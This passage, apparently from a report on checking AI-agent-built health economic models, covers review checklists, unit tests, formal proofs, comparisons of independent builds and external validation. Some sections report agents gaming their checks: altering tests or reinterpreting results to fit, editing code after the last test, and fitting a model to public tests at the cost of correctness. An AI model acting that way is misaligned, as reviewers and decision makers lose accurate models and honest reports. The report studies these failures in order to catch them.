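Checking a result against an exact value can find errors that checking only its direction would miss. One group of students discounted monthly costs by dividing the yearly rate of 3.5% by 12 instead of taking the twelfth root of 1.035. Their results still equal the undiscounted ones at a rate of zero and fall as the rate rises, so they pass both of NICE's tests on discounting. But a cost of £1,000 after 12 months comes out at £965.65 instead of £966.18. The difference is trivial after a year but reaches 1.6% after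 30 years.

TECH-VER can also raise false alarms. According to its list, life-years should fall when a model switches to counting people halfway through each year. This is true if the model was counting them at the start of the year. The three-state model counts them at the end, so the switch raises its life-years under usual care from 2.816 to 2.869.

The developers improved the list by trying it on real models. After running the black-box tests, they read each model cell by cell or line by line and added or changed a test when they found an error the tests had missed. There seems to be no published figure for the share of errors that the final list finds.

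### The Canadian tool

Coyle, Haines and Lee (2024), in *The Development of a Model Validation Tool*, present a list of 53 items for CADTH, then Canada's health technology assessment agency. They drew on other agencies' practice, published checklists, interviews and a survey of reviewers, then tried the draft alongside several of the agency's own reviews. Those trials led to clearer wording but did not measure how many errors the tool finds.

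Each item is a statement that the reviewer answers with yes, no or, for some items, not applicable. For every "no", the tool gives the likely consequence: a possible error, a model too unclear to check, or a model that doesn't fit the decision. In Coyle and colleagues' view, a single "no" puts a model's validity in question, and all "yes" answers make validity more likely but don't guarantee it. They want someone who did not build the model to fill in the form.

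The tool goes much further beyond calculation than NICE's list and TECH-VER do. Twenty-five items cover the decision problem, the structure and the clinical evidence, 18 are black-box tests, and only two involve reading the code. The other eight are about whether the model is clear enough for anyone to check.

Three of the clinical items could expose the planted fault. The reviewer finds out whether a treatment affects mortality, by which routes, and how much each contributes. A drug might keep patients out of states with a high risk of death, prevent fatal events such as heart failure, cause fewer fatal side effects, or act directly on survival. The modeller should make it possible to switch each route off.

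In the three-state model, the drug should extend life only by keeping people out of the Sick state. The reviewer tests this by giving Sick people the same 0.02 risk of dying as Well people, so that avoiding sickness no longer extends life. The drug's benefit then falls from 12 days to zero in the correct model, but patients on the drug still live 21 days longer in the faulty one, which can only come from an effect that isn't in the specification. The test takes a minute, but the reviewer must know from the specification which effects the drug should have.

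Only one of the tool's own black-box tests could have found the fault. Like the TECH-VER test, it swaps the inputs of two treatments, so it works only if the two arms have separate formulas. Another test sets mortality to zero and requires equal life-years in both arms, and the faulty model passes it for the same reason that it passes NICE's test 7. However, the tests that change a drug's effectiveness specify an expected result only for QALYs, so they avoid the false alarm about cost.

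Another item warns against Excel functions such as IFERROR, which replaces an error message with a value the programmer chooses. If a calculation fails in a few of several thousand runs and the function enters zero QALYs each time, the average will be slightly wrong and no error message will appear. R and Python have equivalents, so a reviewer of agent-written code should search for them too.

### How much the checklists cover

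Most published checklists contain few tests of this kind. *Technical Validation of Health Economic Models*, a review presented by Tokarz, Szende and Veljanoska in November 2025, found 30 relevant checklists after excluding national guidelines. Twenty-two dealt mainly with methods or reporting, and only eight with technical faults. None covered the flow of data through a model or the faults that can arise from adapting a model to another country. The second gap matters more now that agents can make such adaptations in minutes.

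Tokarz and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, combined the eight technical checklists with their own tests to make a list of 130 tests, each with an expected outcome. The number of tests is a poor measure of quality, although a longer list should catch more errors. Eight of NICE's nine applicable tests give no information about the planted fault, and a hundred more of the same type might not either. In manufacturing, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's generic checks also found only 11 of 45 seeded errors.

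### Reading the formulas

White-box testing can find faults that leave no trace in the results. Coyle and colleagues recommend working in both directions. The reviewer starts from the ICER and traces each figure back through the totals and the yearly numbers of people to the inputs, then picks an input and follows it forward to everything it affects. In the faulty model, a reviewer who follows the risk ratio forward finds it in two formulas, although the specification allows it in only one.

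In TECH-VER, the reviewer reads a few essential calculations and whatever behaved oddly. For the Canadian tool, Coyle and colleagues recommend that the reading cover every input that matters to the results, even if no test has raised a concern. Their advice is safer for an agent-built model because the reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

The simplest part of this work is comparing the numbers in the code with those in the specification. In *OceanCoder* (2026), a study of AI-written simulations for ocean engineering, researchers inspected 100 programs by hand and judged 52 to be invalid. Of those 52, 22 passed a check that the program ran to the end. Sixteen of the 22 had the wrong settings, such as a line diameter of 55 mm when the task required 70 mm. Comparing the settings with the task caught all 16, and a check on the outputs caught the other six.

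A reviewer can turn much of the specification into yes-or-no questions about the code. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* describes a language model that checks scripts against questions like these, such as whether the time step is 1 femtosecond. For the three-state model, one question would be whether the risk ratio appears only in the formula for falling ill.

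### Assertions and unit tests

Software engineers test code as well as read it. Dasbach and Elbasha (2017) wrote in *Verification of Decision-Analytic Models for Health Economic Evaluations* that health economists seldom verified the accuracy of their code, and proposed borrowing methods from software engineering.

One such method is the assertion, a line in the program that raises an error or a warning whenever a stated condition is false. The usual assertion in a Markov model checks that each row in the table of yearly probabilities adds up to 1, since everyone who starts the year in a state must end it in that state or another.

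| People on the drug who start the year Well | Still Well | Sick | Dead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Faulty model | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |

The faulty row passes because the program calculates the share still Well as the remainder. An assertion like this detects impossible numbers, but it misses the 0.01 because that is a possible risk of death.

A unit test runs one small part of the program and compares the result with a known answer. The reviewer could work out from the specification that the drug's row should be 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, and have the test compare the program's row with those numbers. The test would find the fault at once, and again if an agent reintroduced it in a later revision.

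The package *assertHE* (Smith, Samyshkin and colleagues, 2024) supplies ready-made checks for models written in R. Its functions check whether probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and rows add up to 1, whether the cohort keeps the same size, and whether the number of dead ever falls. The package also draws a map of the program, with a circle for each function and arrows showing which functions call which others. The colour of each circle shows how much of the function's code the unit tests run. Green means more than 80%, and red means less than 20% or no test at all.

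Such a map is useful for a large program. Smith and colleagues drew one for a kidney cancer model of about 25,000 lines, built for a NICE pilot. Unit testing was outside the project's scope. A reviewer could start with the red circles that many other functions depend on.

A green result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentage measures which lines the tests run, not whether the tests would detect a mistake in them. A test that only adds up the drug's row would turn the faulty function green. Smith and colleagues warn that users may rely too heavily on the checks, which are not exhaustive and can't establish clinical validity. They want modellers to bear the burden of proof, with a model "guilty unless proven innocent", and they call for research into whether the package makes reviews better or faster. Several of them work for a company that offers this kind of programming,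 and others work for the drug company GSK.

### When the agent writes the tests

An agent can write unit tests as quickly as it writes models, but it may put the same mistake in both. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers examined how the agents had checked the 249 incorrect submissions.

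| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of wrong submissions |
|---|---|
| Tested too few situations | 73% |
| Relied on general properties | 70% |
| Put the same error in the test and the program | 29% |
| Changed the test or reinterpreted the result to fit | 12% |
| Changed the program after the last test | 6% |
| Allowed too wide a margin | 4% |

A submission could have several weaknesses. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did the classifying and the three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases. A fourth judge settled the rest.

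The second row includes checks much like adding up the rows of a Markov model. One agent took the symmetry of a table of numbers as a sign that its formulation was right, but the program failed on a distorted shape. The third weakness appeared when an agent misread what a material property meant and used the misreading in both its program and its tests' expected answers. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks. Likewise, an agent that believed the drug should halve both risks would write a unit test that expects 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

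Writing good tests also seems to be a separate skill from writing good programs. Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87% of the time). But only half of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 83% of GPT-6 Astra's tests.

Hamdi and colleagues then had Astra write the programs and Fable test them without seeing the code. The pair got 79 of 85 programs right, compared with about 70 for Astra alone. However, Astra alone could not run its code, so some of the improvement may come from running the code rather than from having a separate tester.

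### What a machine-checked proof can guarantee

Even a good unit test covers only the inputs someone thought of, while a formal proof can cover every input within stated limits. Someone states in a precise logical language a property the program should have, a person or an AI writes a proof that the program has it, and a separate program checks each step.

Until recently, formal verification took experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specific ways of running the code. They show that, on a mathematical model of the computer,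 the program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed assertion for any input under 64 megabytes.

A proof that a decision model never crashes would be of little use, since silent errors don't cause crashes. It is more promising to prove that the model's assertions never fail. For example, the three-state program could contain an assertion that the drug doesn't change the risk of dying while Well. A proof that this assertion never fails would rule out the planted fault for every possible set of inputs, however the fault was coded.

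A proof can also show that a program follows a whole written standard. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, describes a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the compression method zlib follows its published specification. In principle, someone could do the same for a Markov model, whose rules are far simpler, but health economics seems to have no published example.

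No proof can show that the specification is right. If the drug stops working after a year, the true ICER is £67,400, even if the program is proved to implement the specified three years of benefit. An agent can also mistranslate the specification into logic. If it misreads the specification and writes that the drug halves both risks, it can then produce a valid proof that the faulty program does this. A reviewer would still have to read the logical statements, though these should be far shorter than the code.

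Less complete automatic checks can also help. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira cite a study of AI-written programs for industrial controllers. Adding a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker, which searches the states a program can reach for rule violations, raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026), automatic mathematical checks cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 scientific simulations. Those checks test whether the equations have a well-behaved solution and how far the computed answer could be from it. They would probably help less with a cohort model, where the arithmetic is simple and the usual problem is a wrong rule or number.

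### Repeating tests on every new version

A script can run the nine applicable black-box tests on the three-state model in well under a second, so the reviewer can rerun them after every revision. The reviewer should also record which version passed, because some of the agents that Hamdi and colleagues studied changed the code after their last test and submitted it unchecked.

But a builder that knows the tests can pass them without building a better model. NICE's list is public, and an agent that has it can adjust its program until all the tests pass. The correct version of the three-state model fails test 14, so an agent told to pass every test would have to make the model wrong, for example by replacing £5,000 with £500.

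It is still useful for the agent to run the public lists itself, provided that it reports and explains failures instead of removing them. This catches honest mistakes before a person spends time on the model. The review still needs hidden tests, and a good one would be to switch off the only way the drug extends life in the model. Hidden tests take more work than the public lists because someone has to devise them for each specification, but they are also much harder for a wrong model to pass.

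## Comparing independently built models

A reviewer using a black-box test has to work out what the model should do. Comparing two models takes less foresight, because any difference between them is a reason to investigate. Health economists call such comparisons cross-validation and do them in two ways.

One way to check a model is to have two builders work separately from the same specification. Their results should be identical, apart from rounding and, in a simulation, chance. If one build of the three-state model gives an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) of £33,257 and the other gives £24,211, either a builder made a coding mistake or the specification can be read in two ways. The comparison reveals the discrepancy even if the reviewer didn't already suspect a problem with the risk of death.

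The other way is to let each team choose its own structure for the same decision. Suppose a second team believes that 10% of Sick people recover each year and go back on the drug. Its model gives an ICER of about £36,300, which is above NICE's range, although neither team has made a coding mistake. The decision depends on whether patients recover, which a clinician has to settle.

It helps to test differences in structure separately from differences in code. If both differ, the reviewer can't easily tell which one caused a gap between the models' results.

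### Three versions of an HIV model

In *Implementing parallel spreadsheet models for health policy decisions*, Bailey, Bono and colleagues (2018) measured how many errors a comparison finds after the usual checks. They used a spreadsheet model, developed for decision makers in Haiti, that moves people with HIV between 48 health states over 15 years. They made three versions of it: one with formulas that referred to other cells by name, one with formulas that referred to them by column and row, such as A1, and one that multiplied tables of probabilities.

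One programmer then made the same three revisions to every version. The first let patients who had dropped out return to care, the second started everyone on treatment at diagnosis, and the third followed new international guidelines on when to start treatment.

After each revision, Bailey and colleagues ran the standard checks, which resemble the black-box tests in the previous section. These included looking for unreasonable or negative results, setting risks to 0 or 1, starting everyone in one state, and following the size of a single cohort. After these checks, they compared the versions cell by cell and counted any nonzero difference as an error.

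| Version | Original errors | Propagated errors | Cells off by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell names | 18 | 2,175 | 35% |
| Columns and rows | 24 | 1,593 | 25% |
| Probability tables | 16 | 563 | 6% |
| All | 58 | 4,331 | 22% |

An original error is a programmer's mistake in a cell, and a propagated error is a wrong result or copied formula that follows from it. In one case, the three versions gave 24,056, 30,025 and 24,056 as the number of people outside care in 2013. A single wrong cell reference caused the difference and had spread to ten more health states. The error took ten minutes to find and correct.

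The errors that survived the checks were often large enough to matter. After the guideline revision, these errors changed the model's main results by 3% to 16% in the version with cell names and by 26% to 76% in the version with columns and rows. In the version with probability tables, the main results were right even though 154 cells were off by more than 5%, so comparing only the main results would have missed those errors.

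The error count is hard to generalise because one programmer made all three versions. Bailey and colleagues point out that the programmer's familiarity with the model may have kept errors down, but that the programmer may also have repeated some mistakes across versions, which would raise the count. If the programmer had misread a planned revision, all three versions could have contained the same mistake, and comparing them would not have revealed it. That may be why only one of the 58 errors was a logic error, while 69% were references to the wrong cell. Logic errors were much more common in the NICE appraisals that Radeva and colleagues reviewed.

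### An error in an expert's factory model

In the welding-workshop study, the comparison exposed a mistake in the model meant as the standard. The workshop makes steel joints for the foundations of offshore wind turbines, and experts had published a model of it in FlexSim, a commercial simulator. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had agents rebuild the model from a written specification, and compared the working days per foundation in each model.

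| Model | First specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | 4.84 | 4.98 |
| Agents using SimPy (three runs each) | 5.11 to 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Agents using SimuLean (six runs each) | 4.86 to 5.12 | 4.96 to 5.00 |

The three SimPy models followed the specification literally and agreed with each other, but they were all about 6% slower than the published one. A mistake by one agent was unlikely to explain this. The welder, robot, cutting station and testing crews were busy for the same number of hours in every model, which suggested that the gap came from waiting or transport. The researchers checked the published model stage by stage and found that one assembly step occupied a crane in the wrong part of the building. Correcting this raised the published figure by 3%.

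That was enough to affect the plan, which called for the workshop to finish one foundation every five working days. Results from the published model had suggested a small margin, but the corrected models met the target in only about half of their runs.

All nine agent-built models of the corrected specification came within 0.4% of the corrected expert model. The comparison did find a real error, but the final agreement is less impressive because it is partly a result of reconciling the specification with the expert model. The researchers had written the first specification from the published model, so both contained the same crane mistake, and that mistake probably doesn't explain the whole 6% gap. When the researchers corrected the specification, they also changed two rules about handling materials to match the published model. The SimPy results then fell from about 5.13 days to 5.00.

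Before the correction, some of the SimuLean models closest to the published figure came from agents that had admitted to approximating some of the rules. Judging the models by how well they matched that figure would have favored the less faithful ones.

### Why agreement can mislead

Two builds can also agree because both are wrong in the same way. Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by running several separately written programs and using the majority result, assuming the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200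 random tests before it entered the experiment.

In a million further tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students from both universities made these common faults. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different arrangements. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge rather than to flaws in the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment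 and revised. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others.

Builders can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because some parts of a task are harder than others. Suppose a specification has ten points where a builder could go wrong, and each builder makes one mistake on average. Suppose also that any two builders who go wrong at the same point make the same mistake, so their results still agree.

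| | 10% risk at every point | 1% risk at nine points, 91% at one |
|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes per build | 1 | 1 |
| Average mistakes that two builds share | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Share of the first build's mistakes that a comparison exposes | 90% | 17% |

With equal risks, the chance that both builders go wrong at any one point is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With one hard point, the average chance is (9 × 0.01² + 0.91²) ÷ 10, or 8.3%. In general:

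average chance of a shared mistake = (average risk)² + variance of the risk across points

The variance is zero only if every point is equally risky. The operator task in the manufacturing study was a hard point, since 15 of the 18 agent-built models counted breaks as work. If a reviewer had picked two of the 18 models at random, there would have been a 69% chance that both were wrong and a 2% chance that both were right.

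### How often language models share mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent.

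Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. The task is to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in several agent systems. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed exactly the same tests.

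Using several programs still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured which kinds of variety help most. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems and took majority votes among five programs. Voting raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same language model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The figure was 37% when the programs shared a programming language and 42% when they shared a style of prompt. Rewording the request and giving it to the same language model is therefore a poor way to get a second build.

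Two different language models can make many of the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time for the most similar pair and 2% for the least similar. Company names are an unreliable guide to how similar two models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated a direct link between them.

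It is unclear whether better language models share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models made more distinctive mistakes. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither included the latest models. A reviewer who plans to use a pair of models can give both a few small modelling tasks with known answers and count the mistakes they share.

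*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) warns that agreement between models from different companies is not by itself evidence of correctness. In its sample of 46 science questions, four models got the same six wrong. But the warning is slightly too strong for decision models, because comparing them exposes some mistakes even in the bad case calculated above.

### How to run a comparison

The second builder should differ from the first as much as practical. If an agent builds the second model, it should at least use a different language model, and preferably a different programming language too. For a model as small as the three-state one, a person with a spreadsheet is probably better, because people may not share an agent's habits. If a model is too large for a person to rebuild in full, they can rebuild only the parts that matter most to the decision. Knight and Leveson expected most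 software projects to do something similar, because few could afford to write everything twice.

Agents have made it much cheaper to build a second model. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira estimate that an engineer would need about two weeks to build and debug a model like the workshop one, which an agent wrote in SimPy for about $2. Explaining the differences between the models still takes time. Bailey's programmer spent about seven of some 20 hours finding and correcting errors.

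The second builder should see the specification, the table of inputs and the definition of each output. The first build's code, results and tests should stay hidden, along with any published answer. An agent therefore needs a fresh session and a folder that doesn't contain those files. Knight and Leveson answered questions by email, and when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to every student. A reviewer should do the same, because an answer that only one builder receives can create a difference between the models.

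The second builder should also not see the first agent's log of assumptions until after the first comparison. If the second builder fills a gap in the specification differently from the first, the results will differ and the reviewer will find the gap.

Neither builder can correct a specification that is clear but wrong. One remedy is to have two people write separate specifications from the original sources and compare them before anyone starts programming. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that did this in a formal language and checked mathematically that the two versions were consistent.

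Two cohort models should match exactly, apart from rounding, in their intermediate numbers as well as the ICER. For simulations, Bailey and colleagues suggest giving both models the same random numbers. This works only if both programs use the numbers in the same order, which separately written programs rarely do. Otherwise the reviewer has to run each model many times and set a margin that suits the decision. In the workshop, a 5% margin would have flagged the 6% gap that led to the discovery, but not the crane error itself, which changed the result by only 3%.

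When the results differ, the reviewer looks for the earliest point at which the models part. For the two builds with ICERs of £33,257 and £24,211, the search could go like this:

1. Compare the treatments separately. The results for usual care are identical, so the difference must be in the drug arm.
2. Find the first number that differs. After one year on the drug, both builds have 50 Sick people, but one has 20 deaths and the other 10.
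3. Change one input at a time. With a risk ratio of 1, the builds agree, so the difference comes from the way one of them applies the drug's effect.
4. Check the specification. It allows the drug to change only the risk of falling ill, so the build with 10 deaths is wrong. If the specification had been unclear, the reviewer would have had to correct it first and then both builds.
5. Correct the fault and compare everything again, since one difference can hide another.

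Reviewers should settle disagreements between models by checking the specification and the evidence behind it, not by taking a vote or relying on the builder's reputation. A vote would usually have produced the wrong answer on the operator task, and trusting the expert would have left the crane error in place.

### The Mount Hood challenges

Diabetes modellers have compared models with different structures since 2000, when the developers of two models met for a weekend at Mount Hood in Oregon and ran the same scenarios. *The Mount Hood Diabetes Challenge*, by IHE, a Swedish institute that enters its own models, describes how the meetings now work. They take place about every two years, usually with more than ten teams. The organisers send out instructions, and each team submits its results before the meeting. A discussion leader then presents the results side by side, and the teams try to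 explain the differences. Modellers of dementia and of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, have started similar exercises.

The organisers of the 2022 challenge tried to isolate the effect of model structure. *Examining the Impact of Structural Uncertainty Across 10 Type 2 Diabetes Models* reports that ten groups estimated the value of three treatments in two populations without seeing each other's results. All ten received the same starting population, costs, utilities, time horizon and discounting instructions. Any remaining differences therefore had to come mainly from how each model represents the disease and its treatment, although such an exercise can't rule out coding faults.

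In the 2016 challenge, Palmer, Si, Tew and colleagues (2018) asked the groups to reproduce two published studies from the articles alone and to report the assumptions they used to fill any gaps. *Computer modeling of diabetes and its transparency* reports that the groups came closer to the results of the study that described its inputs more openly. With only two studies, other differences between them could also explain this result, but it is consistent with what happens when agents rebuild models from incomplete descriptions. The challenge led to a checklist of the inputs that a diabetes study should publish.

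These exercises depend on several established models of the same disease, which may not exist when a new drug treats a rare condition. An agent could now build a second structure quickly. But if the same agent chooses both structures, they may rest on the same assumptions, so a clinician or another modeller should propose the alternative.

### NICE's disease-specific reference models

NICE sees differences between models of the same disease as a problem because they can lead to inconsistent recommendations and make committees discuss the same assumptions repeatedly. In September 2025, it set out two remedies. The first is a disease-specific reference model, a working program that is developed independently of the companies, validated, and made available to them. The second is a disease-specific reference case extension, a written standard for models of one disease. It can specify the treatments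 to compare, the health states and how they relate, and the data to use.

NICE chose to start with the written standards. It will consider providing a reference model in some circumstances, either by adapting an existing one or by building its own. But these models are expensive to build and maintain, and NICE would also have to settle who owns them and how to protect companies' confidential data.

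In May 2026, NICE published its first reference case extension, for managing overweight and obesity in adults (Kemmis Betty, Claxton and colleagues, *NICE Obesity Reference Case Extension Setting Standardised Methods for Economic Evaluation*). Modellers had approached obesity in many different ways because its treatment has long-term benefits and affects several other diseases. The extension covers model structure, clinical inputs, quality of life and costs. A second extension, for the liver disease metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, is due in 2026 to 2027.

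Some elements of an extension are "required" and others "recommended". Modellers must justify any departure. In its responses to the consultation on the *Disease-specific reference case extension* for obesity, NICE said it would accept departures from required elements only in exceptional circumstances.

An extension could make comparisons easier, because two companies' models of obesity would start from much the same specification and a reviewer would have fewer differences to explain. An agent could also build a comparison model from the extension's detailed text. But a questionable assumption in the extension would go into every model that follows it, and comparing those models would not reveal it. A coding fault in a shared reference model could also affect every appraisal that used it, so that model would need an independent second build more than any single company's model does.

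## Testing what-if answers and predictions against outside data

Comparing models with real-world data can sometimes reveal a mistake that they all share, which comparing them with each other cannot do. External validation uses data that nobody used to build the model, and predictive validation uses events that happen after the forecast. Checking a model against the data used to build it is a weaker test. *Validation of a model to investigate the effects of modifying cardiovascular disease* calls this check necessary, but points out that the model and the data depend on each other. In *Policy models for preventative interventions in cardiometabolic diseases*, a review of models for preventing heart disease and diabetes, all the studies had assessed face and internal validity, but only 53% had done external validation.

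Outside data can change a model's answer a great deal. Suppose a new patient register shows that Well people on usual care fall ill at 5% a year, not the 10% in the three-state model. The drug still halves the risk, but it prevents less illness, so the ICER rises from £33,300 to £76,300.

Such a register would not expose the earlier silent error, in which the drug also halves the risk of dying while Well. That error leaves the results for usual care unchanged, so the faulty model matches the register as closely as the correct model does.

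### A diabetes model that predicted twice as many deaths

The UK Prospective Diabetes Study followed people with type 2 diabetes between 1977 and 2007. Researchers used its data to build a simulation of patients' complications, deaths and costs, which became NICE's preferred model for assessing diabetes treatments. The second version's results agreed well with the outcomes of the study's own patients over 25 years.

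*Performance of the UK Prospective Diabetes Study Outcomes Model 2* (Keng, Leal and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on data from 14,569 people in ASCEND, a British trial that recruited patients between 2005 and 2011 and followed them for about seven years.

| Event within seven years | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 18.7% | 9.4% |
| Death from heart disease or stroke | 7.5% | 2.0% |
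| Heart attack | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Stroke | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other heart disease from poor blood supply | 5.1% | 5.8% |

Treatment had improved since the older study, and smoking had fallen from 31% to 8%. Three quarters of the ASCEND patients took a statin, while 0.3% of the older study's patients took any drug to lower their blood fats. The model already accounts for smoking, cholesterol and similar risk factors, so Keng and colleagues suspect that better care and earlier diagnosis have reduced risks in ways the model doesn't capture.

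The comparison has some weaknesses. ASCEND excluded people who already had heart disease. Most patients gave blood samples only at the start, so the researchers projected later values with the model's own equations. When they held those values constant instead, the model still overpredicted deaths by 79%, compared with 98% in the main analysis.

The model's apparent success in the last row of the table was partly luck. That row includes operations to restore blood flow to the heart, which had become much more common. With those operations excluded, the model overpredicted this kind of heart disease too.

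Keng and colleagues also calculated how the errors would affect a decision about a hypothetical treatment that cuts deaths from heart disease and stroke by 15%. The treatment would add 0.218 QALYs per patient at an ICER of £25,585 under the model's predicted risks, but only 0.058 QALYs at an ICER of £105,540 under the observed risks.

Comparing diabetes models with each other might not have exposed the problem, because several use risk equations from the same study. In a recent Mount Hood challenge, this model and others with the same equations overestimated deaths from heart disease and stroke.

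### Whether a decision model has to predict well

Some health economists doubt that prediction is a fair test. *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* describes the dispute. Weinstein and colleagues concluded that few healthcare models could ever pass a predictive test, because circumstances change and the data are seldom good enough. They also concluded that such models could still help people make decisions. Sculpher and colleagues argued that prediction was the wrong test altogether. Citro and Hanushek distinguished between predicting the level of an outcome and predicting the difference between two options. A decision depends mostly on the difference, and an error that affects both options equally may cancel out.

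In the diabetes example, the error didn't cancel out. A treatment that prevents 15% of deaths prevents 15% of however many deaths the model predicts, so predicting too many deaths exaggerates the benefit. Many health models, including the three-state model, apply a treatment's effect as a proportion, so a reviewer should care about their predicted levels as well as the differences.

### Forecasts of cancer survival

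Cancer appraisals rely heavily on forecasts. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* cites a review of NICE cancer appraisals in which the evidence covered 2.9 years on average and the companies extended it to 25.2 years. *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data for Anti-Cancer Drugs* (Gibbons and Latimer, 2024) reports that 41% of NICE's cancer drug decisions between 2015 and 2017 relied on survival data from trials with limited follow-up.

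*A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) compared companies' survival forecasts in NICE appraisals of immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack a cancer, with later results from the same trials. In the ten appraisals that had survival data from the start, the forecast share of patients alive was 1.9 percentage points too low on average. The errors ranged from 9.2 points too low to 4.6 points too high. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the comparison looked only about nine months beyond the original data, while the models projected survival decades ahead. Merck Sharp & Dohme, which sells one of the drugs, funded the study.

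Two other studies found larger problems. *Parametric Survival Extrapolation of Early Survival Data in Economic Analyses* (Everest, Blommaert and colleagues) fitted curves to early data from 32 cancer trials. Its projections of average survival were off by a mean of 3.2 months, and longer projections had larger errors. *Assessing the Performance of Alternative Methods for Estimating Long-Term Survival Benefit* (Monnickendam) used 13 kinds of survival model to make 271 projections for immunotherapies, and 184 of the projections were too low. Clinicians' estimates for cancer drugs, described earlier, also tended to be too low.

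A survival forecast that is too low can make a drug look like worse value than it is. In *The Impact of Mature Versus Immature Survival Data on Cost-Effectiveness Estimates*, Smith rebuilt a NICE model of the kidney cancer drug nivolumab and ran it with the original data and with five-year results. With the five-year results, the estimated gain in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) rose from 0.63 to 0.99, and the cost per extra QALY fell from £88,335 to £69,925 at list price.

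Raising every forecast would be a mistake, because some are already too generous. In *Treatment Effect Waning Assumptions Versus Long-Term Evidence for Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, Christmas, Chang and Latimer compared later evidence with the assumptions in NICE appraisals about how long immunotherapies would keep working. The assumptions matched the evidence in three of 13 appraisals, were too generous in four and were too cautious in one. The evidence for the other five was inconclusive.

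### A program that ignored its own records

Even a decision model that matches history perfectly may answer what-if questions wrongly. It has to predict what would happen if something changed, and the historical data may not contain that change.

Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, give an example from a simulated loan business. Every applicant in the records took exactly one day to fill in a form. A language model wrote a program that read each applicant's time from the records but used one day for everyone. The program reproduced every recorded outcome and passed its platform's acceptance check with a perfect score. But when someone asked what would happen if an applicant finished the form in one second, the predicted finish was a full day late. The mistake also affected predictions for other applicants waiting for the same workers.

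No comparison with those records could have revealed the fault, because the correct and faulty programs give identical results whenever the form takes a day. NICE's black-box tests similarly missed the planted fault because they used values at which it made no difference.

### How the researchers tested 86 programs

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues wrote a program called Vouch that decides whether to trust a simulation's answer to a particular what-if question. They tested it on 86 simulation programs covering loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations. Five language models had written the programs on three platforms, two of them specialised systems for generating simulations and the third an ordinary coding agent.

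The main test had 456 what-if questions, such as when a customer's order would be finished if a technician were away for a morning. In some questions, the change had no effect on the outcome, so a check couldn't do well just by rejecting every answer that matched the historical record.

To score the answers, the researchers calculated the correct ones with their own simulators and checked them against separately written programs, which agreed on every question. They counted an answer as correct only if it was within one second or one item. This precision is unusual for a simulation with random events. It was possible because the researchers attached each random number to a particular case and step and printed it in the description of the process, so removing one loan applicant didn't change the random numbers for the others.

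For each question, Vouch works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a precise change, and the software checks that the change is possible. For example, the worker must exist.
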